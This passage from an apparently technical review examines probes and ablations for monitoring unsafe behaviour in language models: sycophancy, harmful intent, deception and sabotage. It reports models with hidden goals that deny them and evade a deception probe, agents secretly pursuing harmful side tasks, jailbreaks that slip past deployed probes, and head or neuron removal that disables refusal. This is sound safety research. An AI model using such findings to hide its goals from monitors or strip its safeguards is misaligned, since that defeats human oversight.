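A probe that reads the full output vector may do much better than one that reads only its length. Suppose 100 of 10,000 cases are unsafe, and the probe catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It then raises 90 correct alarms and 99 false ones, so about 48% of its alarms are correct. False alarms still outnumber correct ones because the unsafe behaviour is rare, which is a problem for any monitor.

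### Sycophancy in individual heads

Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, studied cases in which a model abandons a correct answer because the user expresses doubt. They tested Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B on the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. After each answer, the user replied with a phrase such as "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" Gemma changed a correct answer to an incorrect one on 21% of all questions.

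They trained separate probes on the residual stream and the feedforward output at each layer, and on each attention head. The signal was unusually concentrated among the heads, and only a small set, mostly in the middle layers, gave high accuracy. But for Gemma, a probe on the residual stream at layer 15 was right 99.6% of the time, and the best feedforward probe 97.3%, so detection did not require probing individual heads.

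The heads did work better for steering, which adds a multiple of the probe's direction to the activations while the model generates text. Steering selected heads reduced the share of correct answers that the model abandoned from 41% to 34% in Gemma and from 52% to 25% in Llama. Steering the residual stream left the share at 41% in Gemma and reduced it to 44% in Llama. Steering Llama's heads along a random direction had a similar effect (43%). The most accurate probe therefore did not identify the best place to intervene, although part of the heads' advantage may come from tuning, since Genadi and colleagues tuned both the number of heads and the strength of the intervention.

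The selected heads attended mainly to the user's doubt and to the model's apology. An alarm based on attention alone could therefore respond to disagreement instead of sycophancy. For example, if a head attended to the doubt in every challenged conversation, its alarms would be right only 21% of the time on the Gemma data.

About a third of the 32 best heads for detecting sycophancy also ranked among the 32 best for detecting truthfulness in a single answer. The two sets of probe weights had an average cosine of −0.22, so the probes mostly use different directions. Activity in a shared head therefore does not show which property is present.

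### Harmful intent in attention outputs and the residual stream

He, Sel and colleagues tested whether the residual stream is the best place to look for harmful intent in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Each probe read one kind of activation (attention outputs, feedforward outputs or the residual stream) from all layers together, so the comparison does not test a single head or layer.

Their main measure, log-space AUROC, covers only false-alarm rates between 0.1% and 10% and gives more weight to the lower ones. Guessing scores about 2% on this scale. The best alternative to the residual stream had the following lead, in percentage points:

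| Model | Chemical weapons requests | Biological weapons requests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.0 (feedforward) | 1.5 (attention) |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 (feedforward) | 3.6 (feedforward) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.9 (feedforward) | 2.4 (attention) |

The paper summarises the result as a 7–12% gain for attention and feedforward activations, but this range applies only to the chemical data. On that data, most of the gain came from feedforward outputs, which beat attention outputs by up to 9.8 points. In at least one model, attention outputs therefore beat the residual stream by at most 2.2 points.

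An earlier comparison found a smaller difference. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained probes for 55 kinds of harm, such as employment scams and racial hate, on Llama-3.1-8B. Probes on a layer's attention output averaged 90% test accuracy, compared with 89% for probes on the residual stream. On new data (harmful requests and school maths problems), the figures were 65% and 60%, while guessing would give about 50%.

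Each of these probes had only ten harmful and ten harmless prompts for training, validation and testing combined. A one-point difference therefore means little, and the weak results on new data suggest that many probes learned details of the training prompts. The attention output is the sum of all 32 heads, so this study does not support monitoring a single head either.

### Why a narrower site can do better

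An attention layer computes its output from the residual stream, so an ideal classifier reading the stream at the current and earlier positions could do at least as well as any probe on that output. Real probes, however, are linear, have limited training data and often read only one position.

A probe on a head avoids the noise that other components add to the residual stream. Suppose a head's output differs by two units between harmful and harmless requests, with one unit of noise. A probe on the head then has an AUROC of 0.92. If other components add two units of independent noise in the same direction, the total noise in the stream is √(1² + 2²) = 2.2 units, and a probe along that direction has an AUROC of only 0.74.

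The number of dimensions also matters when training data is scarce. A linear classifier with d inputs can fit any set of labels on d + 1 examples in general position. In Llama-3.1-8B, that is 129 examples for a head and 4,097 for the residual stream. With 1,000 training examples, a probe on the residual stream can therefore fit the training data perfectly without learning anything useful, which a probe on a head usually cannot do.

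How a probe is trained can matter as much as the site it reads from. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report that a linear probe on the residual stream of Gemma-2-9B had a median AUROC of 0.81 over a set of text classification tasks. Earlier work had reached 0.94 with logistic regression, which is also a linear classifier. Kramár and colleagues attribute the gap to training settings chosen for larger probes. Comparisons that use the same settings at every site may therefore favour whichever site suits those settings.

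### Different directions for one property

A successful probe also does not identify a unique direction for the property. Llorente-Saguer summarised each prompt in two ways at the same layer of four chat models, using either the largest value of each coordinate over all the prompt's tokens or the vector at the last token. The harmful-intent directions found from the two summaries were about 73° apart on average. Even so, each had an AUROC of 0.99 on its own type of summary, and their AUROCs on the other type were 0.98 and 0.94.

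An angle of 73° corresponds to a cosine of 0.29, which is a small overlap but roughly ten times what is typical for random directions in models of this width. Monitors using two such directions can agree on which requests are harmful without having found the same feature, if harmful requests change the activations along both directions. For example, if harmful requests shift the activations by three standard deviations of the noise along each of two perpendicular directions, a probe on either one has an AUROC of 0.98.

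Another test removes a direction from the activations and trains a new probe on what remains. The results of the two studies that used this test seem to conflict. When Shah and colleagues removed each probe's direction, new probes were again highly accurate. When Llorente-Saguer ran the test, average AUROC fell to 0.60 for the largest-value summaries and 0.78 for the last token, which Llorente-Saguer interprets as evidence that the signal is concentrated in one direction.

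The studies removed different things, which could explain much of the disagreement. Removing a probe's weight vector may leave a difference between the average harmful and harmless activations that a new probe can use. Llorente-Saguer removed the direction of that difference, so the two averages in the training data became identical. The averages would match whether the difference came from one feature or fifty, so the drop in AUROC is weak evidence for a single concentrated feature.

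Directions can also change when developers train a model further. In Gemma-3-1B, the harmful-intent direction turned by 73° between the base model and the chat version. The base model's direction still had an AUROC of 0.92 on the chat version. But at a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught only 18% of harmful prompts, compared with 75% for a newly fitted direction. The direction changed much less in the other three model families.

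### Sabotage and deception probes over many layers

Monitoring probes can read several layers and positions at once. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained such probes to detect statements that a model has reason to treat as false. Their dataset has 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, labelled by whether the model's last reply contradicts something established earlier. They also tested the probes on AI agents that were secretly pursuing a harmful side task while doing ordinary work.

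After each action, the researchers inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They compared the probe's score when the answer was "No" with its score when the answer was "Yes". All four types of probe read the residual stream at six layers, but they differed in size and in how many tokens they read:

| Probe | What it reads | Parameters (Qwen3.5-397B) | AUROC on held-out training data (Qwen3.5-397B) | AUROC for sabotage (Kimi K3) |
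|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | One token, each layer separately | 25 thousand | 0.925 | 0.89 |
| Small neural network | One token, each layer separately | 6.3 million | 0.956 | 0.94 |
| Covariance | Question and answer, layers together | 3.2 million | 0.997 | 0.98 |
| Axial (a small transformer) | Question and answer, layers together | 7.3 million | 0.998 | 0.98 |

The best probes had AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980 on two sabotage benchmarks, SHADE-Arena and BashArena. The best language models that monitored only the agents' actions scored 0.977 and 0.976.

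Reading more tokens helped less on the large models other than Kimi K3, where the four types of probe were within 0.05 of each other on SHADE-Arena. Even the linear probe, which reads a single token, uses information from elsewhere in the transcript, because the model's attention heads have already brought that information to the token.

Another experiment shows that a model may be unsafe even when a probe doesn't flag it. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to promote a fictional cloud provider to enterprise customers and to deny having this goal. The probe caught 94% of false denials to enterprise customers, with 2% false alarms. When the system prompt described the user as a free customer, the model behaved normally, and the probe flagged only 2% of the same denials. They suggest that in this setting the model may not represent the denial as false, although the same weights still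 contain the hidden behaviour.

### Probes in deployed systems

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes, developed on Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the residual stream at every token of the prompt, but only at a single layer halfway through the model. The findings informed probes that Google has deployed in Gemini.

The rule for combining tokens made a large difference. The table shows results for long prompts, along with an overall error that gives most weight to false alarms on ordinary requests:

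| Monitor | Long-prompt attacks missed | False alarms on long ordinary prompts | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.6% |
| Attention probe, weighted average | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| Attention probe, highest ten-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

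An attention probe is a separate classifier that learns how much weight to give each token. It does not use the model's own attention heads. Averaging token scores fails on long prompts because harmless tokens dilute a short attack. If 100 tokens score 10 and the other 899,900 score −1, the average is −0.999, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. The highest average over any ten-token window can still reveal the attack.

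Kramár and colleagues selected the probe with the ten-token window for further tests. It still missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. They also tested a combined system that passes uncertain cases, about 8% of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This system had a lower error than either monitor alone, although the margins of error were wide. They did not test probes that read every layer.

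*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's defence against jailbreaks aimed at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The paper's main probe is linear and reads all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 together. It averages its scores over 16 tokens during training and uses a moving average in operation, so one misleading token is less likely to cause an alarm. Roughly 1.4% of about 7,000 attempted jailbreaks got past the probe. Probes that read fewer layers consistently did worse.

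For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Cunningham and colleagues combined a linear probe with a classifier based on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. They ran the system on live traffic for a month without letting it block anything. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the Haiku classifier, and the full system would have refused 0.05% of requests. In a separate test, people made about 198,000 attempts to break the system and found one serious vulnerability.

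These systems also weaken the case for monitoring just one head to save computing resources. In Llama-3.1-8B, linear probes on the residual stream at all 32 layers would have 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 weights, the same number as linear probes on all 1,024 heads, so they would need just as little computation. A developer therefore has little reason to read a single head just to save arithmetic, though storing and moving the activations also takes memory and bandwidth.

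### Spread information or a larger classifier

Adding layers to a linear probe also adds weights, so Anthropic's comparison changes both the size of the classifier and the information it receives. The advantage of pooled probes therefore does not by itself show that safety-relevant information is spread through the network.

Even if the extra inputs cause the improvement, every layer may still contain the whole property. In the nine-head example, every head carries the same signal, and pooling helps only because it averages out noise. A component with no signal can also help. If one head contains signal plus noise and another contains only the same noise, subtracting the second from the first leaves the signal. Similarly, a probe on all layers can subtract the residual stream at one layer from the stream at the next, which isolates what that layer added.

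The deception probes are better evidence that size is not the whole explanation. Replacing the linear probe with a neural network 256 times as large, given the same inputs, raised the held-out AUROC from 0.925 to 0.956. The covariance probe reached 0.997 with half as many parameters as the neural network, but it had access to more tokens and to all six layers together.

This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of the wider input. Each figure for the two smaller-input probes is an average over six probes, one per layer, and combining the six probes' scores would probably do better. The covariance probe also uses a different kind of calculation. The neural network was poorly tuned on Kimi K3, where other settings raised its average AUROC on held-out data from 0.917 to 0.946.

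Google's results show that reading more positions can help when the signal is concentrated in a few tokens rather than spread out, because nobody knows in advance where in the prompt those tokens are. The two linear probes in the table use the same layer and training method, and the moving average adds no learned weights. The probe with the moving average missed 1.7% of attacks in long prompts, compared with 99.1% for the other, but it raised many more false alarms.

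None of these studies tests whether information about unsafe behaviour is spread across heads. The deception probes and Google's probes read the residual stream, not individual heads. A direct test would compare the best single head with groups of heads, using the same training data and the same number of learned weights. It would also measure how strongly the heads' errors are correlated, since combining heads that all make the same mistakes improves little on the best single head.

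## Locating safety behaviour by removing heads

A probe can detect information that the model does not use, so researchers also look for safety-relevant heads by removing them (ablation). If a model stops refusing harmful requests when a head is removed, that result does not by itself show that the head represents harmfulness or that a monitor should watch it.

The effect of removing a head can mislead in two ways about whether that head carries a safety signal. The effect may be small even when the head carries a strong safety signal, because other components make up for the loss. It may also be large because many behaviours depend on the head. For example, a model might need a certain head to follow any instruction at all. It would then need that head to refuse harmful requests, but activity in the head would not be evidence that a request is harmful.

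### Why removing a head may change little

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that removing one attention layer during factual recall increased another layer's effect on the output. Earlier work on GPT-2 Small had found "backup heads" that behave similarly. Researchers call this effect self-repair.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it for single heads on ordinary text. A head's direct effect is the amount its output adds to the logit of the correct next token. They replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text, which brings the direct effect close to zero, and calculated

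```
self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect
```

For example, if a head adds 0.5 to the logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair for many heads in the later layers of several model families. The repair was usually incomplete and varied widely from token to token, and on some tokens the model predicted better without the head.

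Some of the effect comes from the final normalisation, the step through which entropy neurons change a model's confidence. Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream, so the scale factor falls from S to a smaller value, S′, and the other contributions to the logits grow. If no other component responds, then

```
change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · change in direct effect
```

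If the logit is 12, a head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ = 1.02, removing the head lowers the logit by 0.27 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimated that normalisation accounts for perhaps 30% of self-repair, and they doubted that a single mechanism could explain the whole effect. Another part comes from neurons that erase what earlier components wrote, since these neurons have less to erase once a head is gone.

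Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that one mechanism can. They gave four models of seven to nine billion parameters statements to judge as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. Instead of simply deleting this signal, they varied its strength λ from 1 (normal) through 0 (no signal) to −1 (the signal for the opposite answer). They then measured how much each later unit r supported the correct verdict:

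```
contribution of unit r = own_r + γ_r · λ
```

A unit with a negative γ_r is a counterweight, which opposes the signal in normal operation. If own_r is 0.5 and γ_r is −1, the unit contributes −0.5 normally and +0.5 once the signal is gone. A simple ablation would make it look as if a backup had switched on, although the unit followed the same rule throughout.

Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the responses at strengths in between, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. The proportion of counterweights may not hold for whole models, because Ahmad and colleagues selected units that promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood. Their evidence on heads comes only from GPT-2 Small, where seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the rule, and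 all seven were counterweights.

If this account is right, ablation measures a head's net effect. Suppose a head adds 2 to a logit and counterweights subtract 1.2 in response. Removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.8. That correctly measures what the model loses, but it understates the signal a monitor could read from the head.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) found a similar drop in opposition in Pythia-410M. Its experiment removed ten retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in the text, one at a time. Heads that normally suppress copying did so less and less, and by the tenth removal almost no suppression remained. Backup heads also contributed more. But cutting only the direct path from the retrieval heads to selected backup heads did not reproduce this increase, so it probably depends on other paths too.

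Testing heads one at a time can also miss groups that matter together. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) searched for sets of heads whose removal moved a model's narratives into a target class of impaired language. In the 50 sets with two or more heads, no head reached the target alone, but the search method guarantees this because it builds a larger set only when no single head is enough. A test that restored the removed heads is more informative. The models answered a median of 4 of 15 test items correctly with a set removed, 5.5 with the best single head restored, and 8 with all heads restored.

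### How concentrated refusal appears

In 2024, Zhou and colleagues used an algorithm called Sahara to find safety-critical heads, mostly in early layers. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, found them mostly in middle and later layers. They scored each head by how far its output extends along the refusal direction, which is the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts.

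The scoring method may explain part of this disagreement. A head that writes directly along the refusal direction gets a high score, but an early head that supplies information for a later refusal may get a low one, even if refusal depends on that head.

Huang and colleagues tested four chat models of seven or eight billion parameters on 50 harmful prompts. Each model has roughly 800 to 1,000 attention heads, and removing a modest share of them, starting with the highest-scoring, made harmful answers much more common. In Llama-2, several heads ranked near the top for every prompt.

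In Qwen-7B-Chat, removing more heads also caused general damage. With 50 of 1,024 heads removed, the model never replied that it was unsure what the user meant, but with 150 removed it did so 36% of the time. These replies are harmless but are not refusals, so the share of harmful answers alone does not show whether a safeguard still works.

Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSeek*, searched for heads and neurons together. Their method learns an on-or-off switch for every unit and looks for a small set that produces refusals, while the rest of the model keeps its other abilities. They also tried searches restricted to heads or to neurons. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B, with scores on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, as a check for general damage:

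| Units removed | Share removed | Harmful requests answered | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.8% | 69.7 |
| Heads and neurons | 3.03% of heads, 0.79% of neurons | 96.9% | 64.2 |
| Heads only | 8.89% of heads | 60.2% | 59.3 |
| Neurons only | 0.32% of neurons | 96.1% | 64.2 |

Removing about 91 heads affected refusal less than removing a small share of neurons, and did more damage to general knowledge. Whole heads therefore seem a poor unit for isolating this safeguard. The comparison is imperfect because Yu and colleagues define a neuron broadly enough to include parts of attention heads.

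Yu and colleagues also looked for a set of heads and neurons that is sufficient for refusal without the rest of the model. This set contained only 0.32% of the heads (about three) but 1.38% of the neurons, so it differs from the set whose removal broke refusal. The reduced model gave no harmful answers, but this is weak evidence of a working safeguard, since a model that produced only nonsense would also give none. In a test on another kind of behaviour, they attributed a zero attack rate to the model's collapse.

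### Spreading a safeguard over more heads

Huang and colleagues then trained the four models to depend less on particular heads. During training on 256 harmful instructions, paired with the models' own responses, they randomly switched off half the heads at each step. They left all heads on during training on harmless instructions, to preserve the models' usual answers. Afterwards, removing the highest-scoring heads increased harmful answers much more slowly. The models also resisted four kinds of jailbreak better:

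| Model | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 38–100% | 0–0.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 74–100% | 0–1.3% |
| Qwen-7B | 81–100% | 0–2% |
| Qwen2-7B | 75–100% | 0.7–21% |

Scores on general benchmarks changed little, and the models did not refuse noticeably more harmless requests. But these comparisons are with the original models, so they do not separate the effect of switching off heads from that of extra safety training.

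Spreading a safeguard makes it sturdier but can make each head less informative. Suppose refusal depends on a total signal of six units, divided equally among the heads that carry it, and each head has one unit of independent noise:

| | Two heads | Twelve heads |
|---|---|---|
| Signal per head | 3 | 0.5 |
| Signal lost if one head fails | 50% | 8% |
| AUROC of a probe on one head | 0.98 | 0.64 |
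| AUROC of a probe on the sum of all the heads | over 0.99 | 0.89 |

The trade-off depends on the signal being split across heads. If training instead gave every head a full copy, the safeguard would be sturdier and a probe on one head would work as well as before. The removal tests do not show which happened.

A safeguard concentrated in a few heads may still be hard to monitor. In the original Llama-2, jailbreak prompts lowered the combined score of the eight most important heads, but different attacks affected different heads. One attack almost eliminated one important head's score while raising another's, so a monitor on the first head alone would probably have missed the attack.

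### Heads shared by sycophancy and lying

The heads that matter for one unsafe behaviour may also matter for others. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) compares two tasks in 12 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. In the sycophancy task, a user states a right or wrong answer and asks for confirmation. In the task labelled factual lying, the model judges whether a statement is true or false, so it does not have to lie.

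For each task, Pandey ranked heads by how much their output differed between right and wrong answers, then compared the top √N heads from each task, where N is the number of heads in the model. By chance, the two sets would share about one head. They shared 40–87% of their heads, with a median of 67%. Since both tasks contrast right with wrong answers, this suggests that the same heads respond to errors in both settings. When seven of the models were explicitly told to lie, the overlap with the sycophancy heads ranged from 25% to 74%.

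The overlap also depends on the ranking method. In Llama-3.1-8B, the tasks shared 21 of their top 32 heads. Pandey then ranked heads by activation patching, which replaces a head's activation with its value on a matched prompt and measures the effect on the answer. By this causal measure, the tasks shared only 3 of their top 15 heads. The overlap stayed high in the other two models tested this way, at 10 and 11 of 15.

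Silencing the 13 shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophantic agreement from 28% to 81%, while accuracy on factual statements barely changed (69% to 70%). The model can therefore judge whether statements are true without these heads, but depends on them to avoid agreeing with a user's mistaken belief. In Qwen3-8B, however, silencing the shared heads reduced agreement by 61 percentage points, so knowing which heads are shared is not enough to predict even the direction of the effect.

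Results for large models show that a null result can be misleading. In Llama-3.1-70B, inserting the shared heads' activations from correct-answer prompts into wrong-answer runs recovered about 13% of the difference between the two, compared with less than 1% for random heads. But replacing the shared heads' outputs with their averages had no detectable effect on agreement. Pandey attributes this to redundancy, but the type of ablation may also matter. In Llama-3.3-70B, replacing the outputs with averages also had little effect, but setting them to zero shifted the difference between the agree and disagree logits by 4.6, compared with 0.2 for comparable random heads.

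The same heads can write in different directions for different behaviours. Agreement with the user on questions of opinion involved many of the same heads, but they wrote in a nearly perpendicular direction (absolute cosine below 0.14). For sycophancy and factual lying, the cosines were between 0.43 and 0.81. A probe on the heads' full output could therefore distinguish opinions from factual errors, even where a measure of their overall activity could not.

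Heads can also keep their role when a model's behaviour changes. Llama-3.3-70B has the same base weights as Llama-3.1-70B but was trained differently afterwards. It agreed sycophantically 3.5% of the time, compared with 39% for Llama-3.1-70B, yet the number of shared heads among the top 72 fell only from 57 to 51. Activity in these heads may show that the model has detected an error, but not whether it will correct the user.

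### Three modes of sycophancy

*Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) divided sycophancy into three modes: agreeing out of warmth, agreeing to win approval, and agreeing to avoid conflict. The researchers gave Gemma-2-9B 948 social situations, each with a persona prompt for one of the modes or a neutral prompt. With an anti-sycophancy prompt also included, a language model reading only the responses identified the prompt 57.8% of the time. Linear probes on the residual stream had perfect accuracy from layer 14 onwards.

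The probes could have succeeded by recognising the persona prompts, so Jain and colleagues tested situations designed to create each kind of pressure without a persona. New probes were right 96.7% of the time in these situations. Probes transferred less well between the two settings, reaching 81.7% accuracy after a correction for the average difference between them.

The modes used largely the same heads. Of the 96 heads in the six layers studied, 26 disrupted the warmth mode at least 1.5 times as much as the other two when removed. No head was selective for approval-seeking or conflict avoidance. Responses in the warmth mode may just be more sensitive to any disturbance, rather than dependent on 26 dedicated heads. The paper lists detailed results for six heads in one layer, and removing any of them disrupted warmth the most.

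Approval-seeking had the most compact representation despite having no dedicated head. Adding its average shift along eight directions to the neutral model's activations recovered 98% of the change in behaviour. Many heads can write to the same direction, so a computation distributed across heads can produce a representation localised in activation space, as it does here. If nine heads each contribute a ninth of a signal along one direction, a probe on that direction can measure the whole signal, although removing any one head weakens it by only 11%.

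Removing the compact directions had less than 7% of the effect of disabling the layer's entire output. One possible reason is that Jain and colleagues removed them only at the last token of the prompt and in one layer at a time. The persona prompt was still in the context, so later heads could attend to it again.

Jain and colleagues also removed pairs of heads. Removing some pairs caused up to 1.74 times as much disruption as the sum of the heads' separate effects, while removing others caused only 0.16 to 0.28 times as much. They interpret the low ratios as heads compensating for each other, but if two heads were each other's backup, removing both should cause more disruption than the sum, because neither would be left to fill in.

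The low ratios may have another explanation, because the measure of disruption grows with the square of the change in the logits when changes are small. Two heads that independently push the logits the same way can therefore have a ratio of up to 2, while heads that push in opposite directions partly cancel and have a low ratio. The low ratios fit opposing heads, like the counterweights that Ahmad and colleagues found, better than they fit backups.

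Attention patterns were a poor guide to which heads mattered. One head's attention shifted more than any other's in all three modes, yet removing it barely changed the output. The head that ablation identified as most specific to sycophancy did not stand out on any of the six measures of attention and output size.

### Would another dataset give the same heads?

A list of safety heads is useful for monitoring only if the same heads recur on new inputs and matter more for safety than for other tasks. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested both properties for circuits, sets of components that a behaviour depends on. They studied five models on six non-safety tasks, such as addition and science questions, with 1,000 examples per task.

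For every example, they selected the 10% of units with the highest estimated importance. A task's circuit consisted of the units selected in at least half of its examples. Consistency is the share of an example's units that belong to this circuit. The specificity gap is the drop in accuracy from removing a task's own circuit, minus the average drop from removing the other tasks' circuits. The paper used two methods to estimate importance, and the table gives both results:

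| Units | Consistency (median) | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and feedforward blocks | 88.6%, 78.4% | 0.7, 5.4 points |
| Individual neurons | 3.9%, 4.5% | 29.4, 26.8 points |

Circuits made of whole components were therefore consistent but barely specific to their task. Removing another task's circuit hurt performance almost as much as removing the task's own. Circuits made of neurons were more specific but less consistent.

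The choice of method affected which components were in a circuit more than the choice of task did. On a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical), the two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23 on average, while one method's circuits for different tasks overlapped by 0.56.

Feedforward blocks account for much of the low specificity. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, of which 14 were feedforward blocks and three were heads. A list of only heads might be more specific, but we can't assume so from these results.

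Different lists can also describe the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a simple copying task from five small Pythia models, varying how common the tokens were and repeating each search three times. The circuits contained different connections, but those found on rare tokens also worked on common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits achieved at least 99% of their performance. The disagreement over whether safety heads are in early or later layers therefore does not prove that the models refuse in different ways.

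The same standards apply to safety heads. Huang and colleagues used 50 prompts from one benchmark, and Yu and colleagues learned their switches from about 100 examples. Yu and colleagues also tested their set of heads on a second benchmark, where removing it raised harmful answers from 7.9% to 81.5%, which is good evidence that the result generalises. They measured general abilities too, but removing a head could leave those intact even if the head serves sycophancy and deception as well as refusal. To show that a list of heads is specific to refusal, researchers would have to compare it with lists made the same way for these related behaviours.

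## Monitoring directions and features instead of heads

One head can serve several behaviours, so its overall activity is a poor signal of any one of them. A monitor could instead track smaller units inside the head, and low rank helps by limiting how many there are. A head of dimension 128 compares tokens through at most 128 pairs of directions, or channels, and copies content through at most 128 more. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 such heads, so it has at most 131,072 channels of each kind, few enough for a developer to list. But the list is useful only if the channels have clear and stable meanings.

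### Splitting a head into channels

Singular value decomposition writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces. For a QK matrix, and leaving out the division by √d_head, this gives

```
W_QK  = Σ_k σ_k u_k v_kᵀ                       k = 1 … d_head
score = x_iᵀ W_QK x_j = Σ_k σ_k (u_k · x_i)(v_k · x_j)
```

The vectors u_k have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, and so are the vectors v_k. The singular value σ_k is the strength of channel k. Each channel multiplies two readings, one of the receiving token along u_k and one of the attended token along v_k. Take a head of dimension 2 in a model of width 3:

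```
        [ 4  0  6]
W_QK =  [−3  0  8]
        [ 0  0  0]

channel 1   σ = 10   u = (0.6, 0.8, 0)    v = (0, 0, 1)
channel 2   σ = 5    u = (0.8, −0.6, 0)   v = (1, 0, 0)
```

If x_i = (2, 1, 0) and x_j = (1, 5, 2), channel 1 contributes 10 × 2 × 2 = 40 and channel 2 contributes 5 × 1 × 1 = 5, for a score of 45. The score alone doesn't show that most of it came from channel 1.

An OV matrix splits in the same way, except that v_k is the direction a channel reads and u_k is the direction it writes. The toy OV matrix from the introduction to rank, which maps (2, 5, 1) to (3, 6, 9), has two channels. The first has a singular value of 3, reads and writes along (1, 1, 2), and contributes (4.5, 4.5, 9) to that output. The second has a singular value of 1, reads and writes along (1, −1, 0), and contributes (−1.5, 1.5, 0).

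### How many channels a head uses at once

*Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (Franco and Crovella, 2024) splits attention scores this way in GPT-2 Small, whose heads have 64 channels. It uses 256 prompts from a standard test called indirect object identification. Each prompt names two people and stops as one of them gives something away, and the model has to name the other. For example, the right answer after "Anna and Tom met for lunch, and Tom handed a book to" is "Anna".

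They examined cases where a head put more than half of its attention on one token. For each case, they treated the largest group of channels whose contributions summed to zero or less as noise and set it aside. Usually 20 or fewer channels remained, and often only two or three. The counts were also small on ordinary text. One head that detects repeated tokens used many channels, which makes sense because it has to compare whole tokens.

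The count alone is weak evidence of structure, because the rule cancels positive contributions against negative ones. If the 64 contributions were independent, normally distributed random numbers and their total was one standard deviation above zero, only about four or five would remain. Each head also tended to use the same channels from prompt to prompt, which is stronger evidence. Removing the signals in these channels usually made the model worse at the task, and strengthening them made it better, even though the interventions barely changed the residual stream.

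*Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* found that one to four channels were typically enough to explain a token's lead in score over the other tokens in Pythia-160M. As a control, the paper rotated the singular vectors at random and kept the singular values, and the contributions were no longer concentrated in a few channels. The concentration therefore depends on the particular directions, not on a few large singular values. This test covered only 12 heads and one prompt.

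### When a channel matches a feature

The same paper studies why a singular direction should correspond to a feature at all. It adds an attention head to the toy model of superposition and trains the feature directions and the head together. The head must attend when the receiving token contains one feature and the attended token contains a particular partner feature.

Let the columns of X be the feature directions on the query side, and the columns of Y those on the key side. For a single relevant pair (x, y), the paper proves that the best QK matrix has rank one, with singular directions

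```
u ∝ (X Xᵀ)⁻¹ x        v ∝ (Y Yᵀ)⁻¹ y
```

If the features spread evenly over the space, X Xᵀ is a multiple of the identity and u points along x. Otherwise, the inverse tilts u away from directions that many features share. The channel then detects the feature well, but its direction differs from the feature's.

Alignment also occurred in a model with 100 features in 50 dimensions, where 20 pairs mattered to the head. Each of these pairs got its own channel. During training, the relevant features became orthogonal to each other, which reduced interference.

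Features in language models are much less evenly spread. The paper's estimates of this unevenness in GPT-2, based on sparse autoencoder features, ranged from 10 to 55 depending on the layer. The theorem on approximate alignment requires a value below 0.5, so it doesn't apply to GPT-2. In simulations with unevenness near the top of the GPT-2 range, the average cosine between features and their singular directions was still above 0.75. The paper did not compare singular directions with known features in a trained language model.

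### Several functions in one head

If channels have separate meanings, a monitor could watch one function of a head and ignore the rest. *Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) looked for such functions in GPT-2 Small by learning a mask between 0 and 1 for every channel in the model's heads and feedforward blocks. A mask near 1 keeps the channel, while a mask near 0 suppresses it or feeds it activations from an altered prompt. Training rewarded low masks but penalised changes in the model's predictions.

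On indirect object identification, about 9% of the channels were enough to reproduce the original model's answer 77% of the time. On a task about comparing numbers, the method kept about 5% of the channels, but the answers matched the original model's only 33% of the time.

They then examined one head in layer 9 that helps copy names. One of its channels responds almost only to the first token of a text. Another separates names from actions, with average readings of +3.5 for names and −4.4 for words such as "went" and "gave". A third responds strongly to names, often more strongly at their first mention.

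These descriptions are based on simple template sentences in which the names are the people and the verbs are the actions, so a channel that distinguished nouns from verbs could look much the same. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi also acknowledge that they have not fully established what each direction causes the model to do.

### More features than channels

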